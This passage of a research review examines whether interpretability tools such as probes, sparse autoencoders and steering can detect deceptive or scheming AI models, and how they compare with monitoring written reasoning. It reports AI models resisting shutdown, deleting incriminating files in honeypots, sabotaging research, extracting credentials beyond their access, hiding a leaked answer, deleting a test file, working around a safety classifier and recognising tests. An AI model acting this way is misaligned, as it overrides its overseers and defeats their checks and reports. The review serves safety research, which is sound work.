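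This is the best evidence so far that a probe can beat a text monitor at a realistic job, but it has limits. The agents pursued the second task because their prompts told them to. The researchers set each detector's threshold on the same episodes they used to score it, so false alarms could be more frequent on new episodes. Commercial models did worse as monitors than the best open models because their providers blocked many requests, so it is unclear how well they would otherwise have done.

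### Whether the test examples are lies

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack the labelled examples needed for the most important test of a deception detector. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. A poker player who bluffs does this. A dog that whines as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may only have learnt that whining gets it let out. To find out, an experimenter would have to vary what the owner believes and see whether the dog adapts. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the dog than the poker player.

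Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is being deceptive. In one benchmark prompt, the model plays a secret service agent with a security breach to cover up, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its answer as fiction, describing the agent's rigid posture and adrenaline before assuring the President that everything was secure. The benchmark would label this dishonest, but a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue is not trying to deceive the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written prompts from this benchmark, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

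A prompt can also change what a model believes. Researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to get the model to say otherwise. Telling it to stop role-playing had almost always worked when it was playing the benchmark's characters. Smith and colleagues think that Gemini had come to believe the prompt, in which case its false statements about its identity were sincere.

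Researchers can avoid the question of intent by looking only for statements the model knows are false, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do. A strategic deceiver must be able to make such statements, and an interrogator can try to draw them out with follow-up questions. But the researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues did so by reading the model's reasoning, but this method cannot show whether a detector works on lies that leave no trace in the reasoning. They also acknowledge that proving a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a way of detecting a lie, so every confirmed example is one that some method can already catch.

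How much this matters depends on the decision. A developer that wants to stop coding agents from misreporting test results can check the reports against the results, whatever the agents intended. Smith and colleagues agree that concrete targets like this may be much more tractable, and that a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. But a developer that pauses a deployment because of a probe, without having seen any bad behaviour, would need evidence that the probe works on strategic deception, which nobody can yet supply.

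### Written reasoning as the rival method

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and another model can read it. Nanda thought that monitoring this reasoning was probably a better first choice than interpretability for early transformative systems. On tasks at the limit of its ability, a model probably has to write down intermediate steps, and these may include a plan to deceive. In Cooney and colleagues' experiment, a GPT-5.5 Pro judge read the reasoning and answers of the models trained to lie and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, against 0.65 for the better probe. But the comparison favours the judge, because the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

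Developers may not be able to rely on this method for long. Smith and colleagues expect that models may do more of their thinking without writing it down, write it in code, or reason in vectors instead of words. Google DeepMind's interpretability team considers reasoning in vectors likely. Training can also accidentally make the written reasoning less useful for monitoring if the score depends on how the reasoning reads, and Hollinsworth and colleagues cite numerous incidents in which developers of leading models unintentionally trained them this way. OpenAI has reported that its newest model's reasoning has become harder to monitor. In 2025, one reader of Nanda's post predicted that the method might well fail on the models people most wanted to control, and said that his own group's AI control research assumed it was unavailable.

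The case for probes is stronger if they still work when a model's reasoning reveals nothing. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that denied having a certain hidden goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. With the reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure, so a text monitor could not have told them apart, but a probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995.

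However, a simpler method did about as well as the probe on eight models with hidden goals, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with the probe's 0.908. After a model's denial, the researchers asked it whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This method requires only the model's output probabilities. But the probes beat it on the sabotaging agents.

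The researchers also kept only lies that a monitor could detect from the model's reasoning, which they then removed. A model that deceives without writing about it would be a harder test, and nobody could be sure which of its responses to label deceptive, for the reasons Smith and colleagues give.

### False alarms when lies are rare

A false alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but it matters a great deal when nearly all responses are honest. Suppose that a model gives a million responses, that 1 in 10,000 is deceptive, and that a probe has 95% detection and 1% false alarms. Then it produces

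0.95 × 100 = 95 correct flags

0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false flags

and the share of flags that are correct is 95 / (95 + 9,999), or about 0.9%. A developer that blocked every flagged response would block about 105 honest ones for each deceptive one.

A probe that caught every lie would barely change this, since it would add only five correct flags. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 for half of the flags to be correct. Measuring a rate that low takes tens of thousands of honest responses from the kind of traffic the probe will monitor.

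False alarms are a bigger problem with agents because agents take many steps. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of steps and the errors are independent, an agent that behaves honestly for 100 steps has a 63% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure would be lower. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that long tasks produced false alarms unless their follow-up question was specific, and they note that false alarms may be a challenge in real deployments.

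A probe that needs little compute is more useful for choosing which responses to examine further. In the example, it narrows a million responses to 10,094, which include 95 of the 100 lies. A monitor that needs more compute can then read about 1% of the traffic instead of all of it. If that monitor also catches 95% of lies and falsely flags 1% of honest responses, and its errors are independent of the probe's, about 90 correct flags and 100 false ones remain, few enough for people to investigate. The errors may well overlap, since a short story about a swindler could trigger both. Among the responses the probe does not flag, about 1 in 198,000 is deceptive, compared with 1 in 10,000 among all responses.

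Google DeepMind's team proposes using probes as the first layer of a hierarchy of monitors. Probes add little compute because they largely reuse what the model has already computed to produce its answer. A closer investigation of whatever the monitors flag, perhaps with other interpretability tools, could then rule out many of the false alarms.

A detector that reads a model's internals should be compared with a small text classifier at the same point in the hierarchy. A fair test would give both the same budget, hide a realistic number of lies in ordinary traffic, and count how many the whole hierarchy catches per hour of human investigation.

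### A model that is not deceiving at the moment

A deceptively aligned model behaves well only because doing so serves some other goal. Hubinger, whom *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* quotes at length, argues that such a model need not be thinking about deception when somebody inspects it. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for finding itself in a jungle. It may only have concluded that pleasing its overseers is a good general strategy. An inspector looking for deceptive thoughts would then find none, even though the model could still seize power if it got the chance.

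This objection applies mainly to inspection before release, because a probe that monitors every output during use will also be running when the model has an opportunity to deceive. The obvious reply is to ask the model about hidden goals, or describe such an opportunity to it, and read its activations then.

In a 2024 experiment that looks encouraging for this approach, researchers at Anthropic studied "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that simple probes distinguished the models' deceptive states from their normal ones with an AUROC above 0.99, although the probes' training examples contained nothing about the trigger or the particular misbehaviour. This shows that probes can detect such a disposition when it is active,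 but not that they can find it while it is dormant. Smith and colleagues question whether these models deceive strategically or merely react to the trigger.

Hollinsworth and colleagues came closer to testing a dormant disposition. They trained a model to steer users towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but only when the system prompt said the user was an enterprise customer. With that prompt, a probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false alarm rate. When the prompt said the user was on the free tier, the same probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials, no better than flagging answers at random. The researchers suggest that the model's free-tier persona in some sense does not believe it has the goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag most of these denials, but an auditor who questioned the model only as a free-tier user would have missed the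 disposition.

Another of their models deliberately did badly at mathematics. The probe's AUROC on the model's denials was only 0.63, but rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Questioning can therefore expose a hidden disposition if the auditor happens to recreate the right circumstances. But the behaviour itself may also be visible in those circumstances, as it would be when an enterprise customer asks where to rent computing power, so a black-box audit might notice it without a probe.

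### Proving that there is nothing to find

Enumerative safety is the idea that researchers could list every feature in a model and check whether any relate to dangerous capabilities or intentions. In principle, this would answer Hubinger's objection, because a complete list would include features that are inactive during the inspection.

Segerie considers this strategy doomed, mainly because danger comes from combinations of features. A feature that responds to pictures of guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that recognises dangerous objects. Situational awareness could make a model dangerous, but it may consist of harmless features for the date, the location and what the user needs, and a model without them would be less useful. He adds that researchers have not defined a feature precisely, and that superposition would force them to check far too many sets of neurons or directions.

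A model could in principle deceive without having a "deception" feature. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program that searches through possible moves. The program may often play a discovered attack, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another, although nothing in the program represents that tactic. Smith and colleagues doubt that language models work in just this way. Researchers who have found directions related to deception have found many of them. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly removed such directions from models' activations and looked for more, counting 20 in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones.

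In the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader proposed a way to work with an incomplete list. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for at most 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they address. Someone else worried that even with 99.9% understanding, many parts that each make sense separately might combine into something unexpected, which is also Segerie's objection.

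A developer might accept a statistical argument instead of a complete list. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is deceptive, and a detector with a 1% false alarm rate finds nothing. The chance falls below 5% if the detector misses no more than about a fifth of deceptive models. The developer could show this with 95% confidence if the detector caught 14 out of 14 independent deceptive test models. Lowering the chance to 0.1% would require a detector that misses no more than about 1 in 250, and showing that with the same confidence would take about 750 test models without a miss.

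Fourteen models is not many, but each would have to be as hard to catch as a real deceiver, and nobody has a confirmed real deceiver to compare them with. Cooney and colleagues split an argument of this kind into steps and found gaps at this one. The testers have to prove that their models hold hidden beliefs, a model may behave differently if it recognises the test, and the testers have far fewer resources than the developers whose training might produce a real deceiver. Cooney and colleagues judge the strong hope to be well out of reach.

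Nanda's position in May 2025 rests partly on the same difficulty, that a researcher who finds no sign of deception cannot know what the search missed. He thinks people who rightly reject behavioural tests as unreliable often don't hold interpretability to the same standard, even though its tools also make errors and leave much of the model unexplained. He hedges his forecast because large numbers of AI researchers might one day make breakthroughs he cannot foresee.

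He recommends combining imperfect defences, one of which is interpretability. The black-box defences could include reading a model's reasoning, editing that reasoning so that the model concludes it is not being tested, and questioning many copies that cannot coordinate their answers. He expects this combination to help most with powerful systems short of superintelligence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective.

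An additional layer helps only if it catches lies that the others miss. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a measure of this called the "black-to-white boost", which is how much a text monitor improves when it is also given a probe's scores. A probe with a lower AUROC than the monitor could still give a large boost if it made different mistakes. The probe and the models' own "yes" and "no" probabilities scored almost the same on the models with hidden goals, and if they also missed the same lies, a developer would gain nothing by using both.

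## Explaining misbehaviour and repairing safety tests

After testing a model, a developer has to decide which results to believe, because the model may behave well only when it recognises a test. If the model does something harmful, the developer also has to decide how severely to respond. Scheming against its developers is cause for alarm, whereas misreading an instruction may require only a clearer prompt.

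Two theories on Nanda's 2022 list are relevant to these decisions. The "force multiplier" theory, which his discussion group ranked first, is the hope that understanding why a model misbehaves will speed up other safety research. The other is that interpretability can find real examples of dangers that theorists have predicted, or show that an apparent example is something else.

### A test that the model recognised

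Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Theorists had expected it for many years, but according to Google DeepMind, researchers saw only minor signs of it before 2025.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports results from 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model has been sharing its employer's proprietary techniques with students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but the model could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none. But more than 80% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it suspected it was being tested.

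A simple repair is to discard the runs in which the model mentions a test. This would have left fewer than 20 honeypots. It would also have left none of the 50 scenarios in a test of research sabotage, because Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion in all of them. The repair also fails if a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

Anthropic had evidence that this might be happening. Its researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model and used it to compare an early version from the last phase of training with the final one. Features for fake, fictional and machine-generated text were among those that had grown most on the misalignment tests, while features changed little on ordinary documents. On the honeypots, the researchers measured features only on the prompts, so the features could not simply reflect the model's own remarks about being tested.

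### Subtracting the awareness

To find out how the model would behave without this awareness, the researchers collected 14 directions that might represent it. Ten were features from the sparse autoencoder. The other four came from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". For each pair, they calculated

v = (activation on the last token of the "test" prompt) − (activation on the last token of the "real" prompt)

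and then subtracted a multiple of v from the model's activations at every token while it worked through a scenario.

Steering with each of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Some directions also made it misbehave, in at most 8 to 9% of the honeypots, but most gave rates of 1 to 5% or zero. In the compliance scenario, the steered model did its routine work and then deleted the incriminating files. The unsteered model had refused without mentioning a test, so unspoken awareness of being tested may have contributed to the refusal.

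The 8% figure does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use. It comes from eight cases in 100, which is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, and it is likely to be an overestimate because it was the highest of 14 results. The honeypots also resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training, so familiarity may partly explain why the original rate was zero.

In other tests, steering raised the rate of research sabotage from zero to a few per cent, compared with more than 40% for the unsteered Sonnet 4. In a test involving financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that awareness explained some but not all of the model's improvement over its predecessors. Google DeepMind later said that the tests were measuring evaluation awareness and not alignment, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

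### Ruling out side effects

Subtracting a large vector from every activation can damage a model, and a damaged model might delete files for reasons unrelated to tests. Researchers need to rule out at least four other explanations of the result.

| Rival explanation | Experiment that would separate it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Any strong push causes misbehaviour | Subtract unrelated vectors of the same size | Ten random features caused no misaligned actions on the honeypots |
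| Steering impairs the model's reasoning | Measure ordinary abilities at the same strength | Not excluded for Sonnet 4.5; no loss on two biology tasks for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| The vector also contains something that supports good behaviour | Steer a model known to behave well even when it believes nobody is testing it | The prompts do not mention good or bad conduct, but Anthropic could not exclude this |
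| Suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises harmful requests, in real use too | Look for the same suspicion in genuine attempts at misuse | Anthropic raised this possibility for Opus 4.6 |

The random features had the same length as the other autoencoder features, but the vectors from prompt pairs varied in length. Google DeepMind reports that one of the prompt-pair vectors worked best, so the control was least well matched to the most important result.

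The choice of steering strength can also bias the results. Anthropic tuned it informally to maximise observable effects while keeping the output coherent. Researchers who choose a strength because it produces more misbehaviour will tend to find misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's team recommends choosing the strength only by how well it suppresses awareness, not by the misalignment rate.

A stricter test would use two models trained to recognise evaluations. One would misbehave at a known rate when it believed it was in real use, and the other would never misbehave. A sound method should bring the first model's measured rate of misbehaviour close to the known rate and leave the second's at zero. The team at Google DeepMind notes that researchers can already train evaluation awareness into open models, as Hua and colleagues did, so the experiment looks feasible.

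Anthropic also looked for the effect without steering. The researchers took 1,000 runs of an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, excluded those that mentioned a test, and checked whether four of the features predicted which of the remaining runs would be misaligned. The features did slightly better than chance, which supports the causal explanation but also means they explained only a small part of the variation in behaviour.

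Steering a model both towards and away from awareness can provide another check. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B barely changed its measured self-preservation bias, while steering towards awareness lowered the bias from 56.7% to 39.9%. Awareness could therefore improve this model's score, but there was no sign that it did so without steering.

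If a model mentions testing less often, that is also weak evidence that it has stopped suspecting a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts to build directions in six open models. At the best layer, each direction separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet a prompt's score barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, with a rank correlation below 0.19 at every layer. In four of the six models, the peak correlation was no higher than for random directions. Steering still changed how much the models wrote about being tested, so a direction can evidently control these remarks without reliably measuring suspicion on a particular prompt. Strong steering also made one model return empty answers.

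### Why sparse autoencoder features did not do better

The vector from a single pair of prompts worked best, which surprised Google DeepMind's researchers. They say they would have predicted an advantage for sparse autoencoders, which are supposed to separate concepts that a crude difference between two prompts might mix.

The likely reason is that the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. They could write a pair of prompts to specify it, whereas an autoencoder has only the features it happened to learn. The features Anthropic tried included "living in a simulation or dream" and "lessons or tests from fate or God", which are related to being evaluated but not the same. The DeepMind team concludes from this and other projects that autoencoders are useful for discovering something unexpected, but that a purpose-built dataset works better once there is a clear target.

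Anthropic's own results are more mixed. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, two vectors stood out for increasing several kinds of concerning behaviour. One came from the fictional and real prompts, and the other was the autoencoder's feature for fake or suspicious content. The researchers also scaled the two kinds of vector differently, so the experiments were not a controlled comparison.

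The autoencoder was already useful before anyone steered the model because it showed that representations of fakeness had grown during training. But the model had also started writing about tests more often, so the researchers had a black-box reason to investigate too.

### Later models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with better controls. It compared the awareness vectors with vectors made from irrelevant pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about it leaving. One of the four awareness vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits, mostly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. The other three awareness vectors and the irrelevant vectors had much smaller effects. Misbehaviour stayed near zero on tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for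 a crime.

This last result is only partly reassuring. On the blackmail test, a tool that translates activations into text still showed fairly high rates of unspoken awareness of being tested after steering. The model may have behaved well because it would do so anyway, or because it still suspected a test.

The biology tasks tested for another predicted danger, that a model deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous abilities. If Opus 4.6 had been hiding its knowledge because it recognised the tests, suppressing its awareness of being tested should have raised its scores, but they did not change significantly.

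Anthropic offered two explanations for the increase in cooperation with misuse. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than the tests suggest, or considering whether it is being tested might be part of how it recognises misuse everywhere. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the company's report, Zvi replied that this did not seem difficult to test. A developer could collect real attempts at misuse and check whether the same test-related representations are active when the model processes them. If so, removing those representations makes the model look worse than it is.

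In April 2026 Anthropic reported similar results for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Suppressing any of three vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour, again mainly cooperation with misuse, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. One vector came from prompts about an agent that behaves differently when nobody is watching. These prompts describe bad conduct as well as awareness, so this vector is more open to the objection about mixed concepts than those used on Sonnet 4.5.

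The researchers also measured awareness directly, finding signs of it in 7.6% of the model's turns in automated audits, mostly unspoken, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In about 2,700 turns of employees' coding sessions, the figure was roughly 0.3%. This difference suggests that the tool was not detecting suspicion everywhere, although ordinary coding is much less dramatic than an audit. A separate probe for awareness agreed only weakly with the tool.

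The problem persists. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on a model released in May 2026, notes that the model mentioned tests more often than Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview did.

Developers and evaluators have already stopped trusting some tests because of evaluation awareness, but they based those decisions on what models wrote. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes Anthropic's explanation for not publishing full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had often written that it recognised the scenarios as tests, and the company inferred that it suspected this even when it didn't mention it. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment for a similar reason. Black-box evidence was enough for these decisions, but steering could provide an estimate of what the model would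 have done if it had not suspected a test.

More realistic tests are the main alternative to steering. Anthropic concluded from the Sonnet 4.5 results that developers need them. The DeepMind team doubts that realism will be enough for long, partly because models can recognise text that another model wrote, which rules out most low-cost ways of making tests. The team could not think of a method that it expected to work better than steering. That is an informed opinion, but the Sonnet 4.5 investigation did not compare steering with more realistic versions of the same scenarios.

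### Scheming or confusion: the shutdown case

Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown concerned the other decision, how severely to respond. The researchers saw signs of confusion in the model's reasoning, and the resistance ended once they stated in the prompt that shutdown took precedence.

This clarification could separate scheming from confusion because it should have ended a confused model's resistance but made little difference to a model that was protecting itself.

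How much such a test shows depends on what a scheming model would do. Suppose an investigator initially gives scheming a 10% chance, and a confused model complies after the clarification 95% of the time. If a schemer would comply only 10% of the time, compliance lowers the probability of scheming to

(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 1.2%

But a schemer that recognised the test might comply 90% of the time, and then the probability falls only to about 9.5%.

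Gemini was probably not such a careful schemer, since it disabled the script openly and explained why in its reasoning. With a more guarded model, an investigator could repeat the clarified test while suppressing the model's awareness that it is being evaluated. If the model resisted again, but did not when steered with irrelevant vectors, confusion alone could not explain the resistance. White-box methods would then have provided evidence that prompting alone could not.

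Why some Codex models occasionally resisted even after the clarification remains unexplained. The DeepMind team speculates that models trained for coding may treat the script as a puzzle to solve, but the team could not investigate this because the models are closed. Outside investigators can change a closed model's prompt but cannot examine its activations.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes a third explanation, that a model may misbehave because it is conforming to what researchers seem to expect. In GPT-OSS-20b, steering with features related to sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. A model that recognises a test is therefore not necessarily scheming.

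The Sonnet 4.5 investigation supports similar caution. It confirmed part of an old prediction, that models would behave differently when they recognised a test. But the researchers found no evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to deceive anyone. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and seldom pursued goals of its own. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. If so, the tests would still understate the risk, but the response would be to improve them, and there would be less reason to warn of scheming.

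### Looking inside after an incident

Anthropic applied several interpretability tools to misbehaviour by early versions of Mythos Preview, including misbehaviour in employees' coding sessions. In one session, the model reported that it lacked the credentials to sign a code change, and the user replied that it had signed changes before. The model then searched the system for credentials and tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it.

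Features related to security risks and unsafe code were active during the search, so the model seems to have represented the danger. Neither these features nor the text explanations of its activations clearly showed that it knew the search was wrong. Steering with the "unsafe and risky code" feature reduced the search in both directions. The model did not consider the search when the feature was subtracted, and refused to do it when the feature was added. An investigator therefore cannot tell from the feature's activity alone whether it is promoting the act or suppressing it.

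In another case, the researchers had to distinguish an accident from a cover-up. The model had instructions not to read certain database records, which held the answer to its task. It then wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggested to the researchers that this part was an accident. The model then submitted the leaked number without saying where it came from, and widened the stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Features for avoiding suspicion were active at that point.

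The model's written reasoning already showed the cover-up, since it said it wanted a range that was "tight but not implausibly tight". The internal evidence mainly added the claim that the search had been accidental, which rests on the absence of certain features. In a third case, the model had deleted a test file, and the text explanations suggested that it was thinking about how somebody would grade its work. The autoencoder showed no feature for this, but here the researchers attributed the absence to the autoencoder, which might have been too small to learn one. If the autoencoder can miss thoughts about grading, it might also have missed an intention to find the answer in the earlier search.

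The tools can also give conflicting evidence about whether a model is to blame. When a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, the model left a place for the user to add the setting later. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active, but the text explanations described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the model knew it was getting around a check but did not think this was wrong. That is plausible, but the researchers reached this conclusion after seeing the evidence, and a suspicious investigator could have given more weight to the secrecy features.

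Simpler methods sometimes worked better for the repair. The researchers struggled to trace changes in misbehaviour to particular internal representations. In some cases they found a cause by searching the training data for phrases or commands from the incident. These searches turned up examples that had rewarded closely related behaviour.

### The experiment these theories require

These cases show why investigators should state the rival explanations before they look at a model's internals. They should also write down what each explanation predicts if they change the prompt, remove the opportunity to benefit, or suppress a particular representation. An intervention is useful only if the explanations predict different results.

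To measure how much access to a model's internals helps explain misbehaviour, researchers could build a collection of incidents with known causes. Some models would have a hidden goal, and others would face contradictory instructions, a broken tool or a user who seemed to want misbehaviour. The harmful act would look similar in every incident. Two groups of investigators would receive the same transcripts and could rerun the models with edited prompts, but only one group could also read and change activations. Each group would assign probabilities to the possible explanations and choose a response, such as correcting the prompt, retraining the model or withdrawing it.

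Each group should be scored on its response as well as its diagnosis. Mistaking a broken tool for scheming could stop useful work and make people less likely to believe the next warning, while mistaking scheming for a broken tool could leave a dangerous model in use. The collection should include models that hide their reasons, since the black-box group has an easy advantage when models reason openly.

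Karvonen and colleagues found that white-box tools did not help to predict the effects of edited prompts. This result covers only part of the experiment, because their predictor could not steer the model and most of the behaviours were simple mistakes. The full comparison would test whether investigators who can intervene on activations do better on incidents where scheming is a serious possibility.

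### Is the force multiplier a separate theory?

Segerie objects that the force-multiplier theory is only as good as the other theories. Helping other researchers has value only if it helps them do something worthwhile, such as auditing a model or detecting deception, and those uses are already listed separately.

The Sonnet 4.5 case supports his point about double counting. Steering was valuable because it improved an audit, so crediting it to both auditing and the force multiplier would count the same benefit twice. But interpretability did not have to audit the model by itself. Other researchers had built the scenarios and the scoring, and steering addressed one weakness in them. Interpretability could contribute in this way even if nobody ever manages to certify a model from its internals. The value of that contribution would still depend on how much developers rely on behavioural tests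 and whether the steered results predict behaviour in real use.

In the shutdown study, interpretability added nothing because black-box methods answered the question. The Mythos Preview investigations fall in between. White-box tools suggested explanations and changed the model's behaviour in informative ways, but searching the training data was sometimes more useful for identifying what needed fixing.

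## Using interpretability tools during training

Five theories on Nanda's list concern the decisions developers make during training, such as which data to use, which behaviour to reward and whether to stop a run that is going badly. Developers could use interpretability to improve human feedback, check each round of a recursive training scheme, spot trouble during a run, or favour models whose behaviour has a short explanation. They could also make it part of the loss, the score that training tries to lower. Nanda found the disagreement over this last theory the most interesting in his discussion group, and researchers have since tested several versions of it.

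### The disagreement in 2022

Nanda's case for auditing finished models assumes that training gives a model no feedback about its internal representations. He compared the model to a person whose mind aliens can read and who doesn't know how to hide deceptive thoughts from them. Including an interpretability tool in the loss gives the model that feedback, so he expected the tool to break.

Others thought that using an interpretability tool during training could keep deceptive models from arising at all. They granted that a sophisticated deceiver might fool the tool, but believed that an unsophisticated one could not, and that models become sophisticated deceivers only after being unsophisticated ones. Penalising the unsophisticated deception that the tool detects would therefore prevent the sophisticated kind.

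*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* gives an ambitious and a modest version of this theory. In the ambitious version, the tool is so good that training cannot game it. In the modest version, gaming the tool is possible but hard enough that training tends to find an aligned model instead.

The two sides therefore disagree about whether a model under this pressure more easily learns to give up the behaviour or to keep it without triggering the tool. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned ones that the detector cannot detect. Segerie raises the same objection. If they are right, the model's behaviour may still improve, but by less than the detector's readings suggest.

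### A test that training never touches

An experiment on this question needs a measure of the behaviour that is not used in training. Researchers would train one copy of a model with the tool and one without, then compare the tool's readings with the independent measure. If both improve, training has reduced the behaviour. If only the tool's readings improve, the tool has stopped tracking the behaviour.

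The independent test has to cover many situations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common defences can leave a model that passes standard tests but still misbehaves in particular contexts. Researchers should also extend the training well past the point where the tool first seems to work, because Nanda worries about what happens under sustained pressure.

A third copy should be trained with better data or a better loss, without access to the model's internals. If it performs as well as the copy trained with interpretability tools, the developer has no reason to adopt those tools for training. Researchers should also check that each copy still learns what it was meant to learn, because a method that stops all learning would also prevent the model from learning bad behavior.

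### Removing a concept, or supplying it

Most of the experiments use emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned models on code with hidden security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question. This provides a useful proxy task, which is to let a model learn the narrow behavior in the training data without also becoming harmful on unrelated questions. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein that found the effect consistently in only two of 12 open models, so a method's success on this task may depend partly on the choice of model.

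Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), developed by Casademunt and colleagues, removes an unwanted concept from the model's activations during training, so the model has to learn to fit the data without using that concept. This resembles ablating the refusal direction, but CAFT can remove several directions at once. Google DeepMind lists it among the notable attempts to influence training through a model's internals. The comparisons described below do not include CAFT, so they provide little evidence about how well ablation works relative to better data.

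Preventative steering, proposed by Chen and colleagues, adds an unwanted concept during training. The researcher computes a steering vector for a trait such as "evil" by subtracting the average activations in helpful answers from those in evil answers, then adds a multiple of it to the activations at one layer. The vector already supplies the trait that would help the model fit bad training examples, so training is less likely to build the trait into the weights. After training, the researcher stops adding the vector.

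Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) independently tested preventative steering in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets of about 5,400 examples each, containing insecure code or subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They then asked it 24 unrelated open-ended questions and used a language model to judge the answers.

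One of the rival methods, inoculation prompting, changes only the prompts. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that training with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" lowers emergent misalignment once the prompt is gone. Another rival penalises the model for drifting from its original output probabilities. The last mixes in 5% of ordinary, harmless examples, chosen by the score

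s = (L_mis − L_al) / (L_al + ε)

Here L_al is an aligned model's average loss on the example's answer, L_mis is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, and ε is a small constant that keeps chance variation from dominating the ranking. An answer scores high when the aligned model's loss on it is much lower than the misaligned models' loss. The researchers then dropped refusals, which had made the trained model less coherent. Selecting the data this way requires only output probabilities.

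The table averages the results over the four datasets. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which a smaller model learnt mathematics by reinforcement learning, which rewarded its successful attempts at problems.

| Method | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Bad answers in the trained domain | Maths accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 35.7% | 90.7% |
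| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 38.3–66.0% |
| Penalty for drift | 1.6% | 19.2% | 87.7% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 91.0% |
| Added harmless data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 91.3–93.7% |

A high figure in the third column is good, because it shows that the model still learnt the narrow task. Preventative steering reduced emergent misalignment by 96.6% on average and selected data by 94.3%, a small difference given that each score comes from a single run. Steering also produced more coherent answers, but it interfered with the narrow task on three of the four datasets and stopped the reinforcement learning from working. The small model scored 66.3% before training, so with steering it either learnt nothing or got worse. Adding harmless data didn't cause this problem, although the researchers chose the data at random in that experiment.

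Kaczér and colleagues conclude that carefully selected data is currently the best defence. Preventative steering therefore passes the independent test but does not clearly beat this simpler method.

### Penalising features in the loss

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, came closer to Nanda's ninth theory by putting sparse autoencoder features into the loss. They first let Llama 3.1 8B become misaligned by training it on bad financial advice, and looked for features whose activity had changed. They kept 20 that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. Then they started again from the original model with the loss

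L = L_task + λ Σ max(0, z_k − z_k⁰)²

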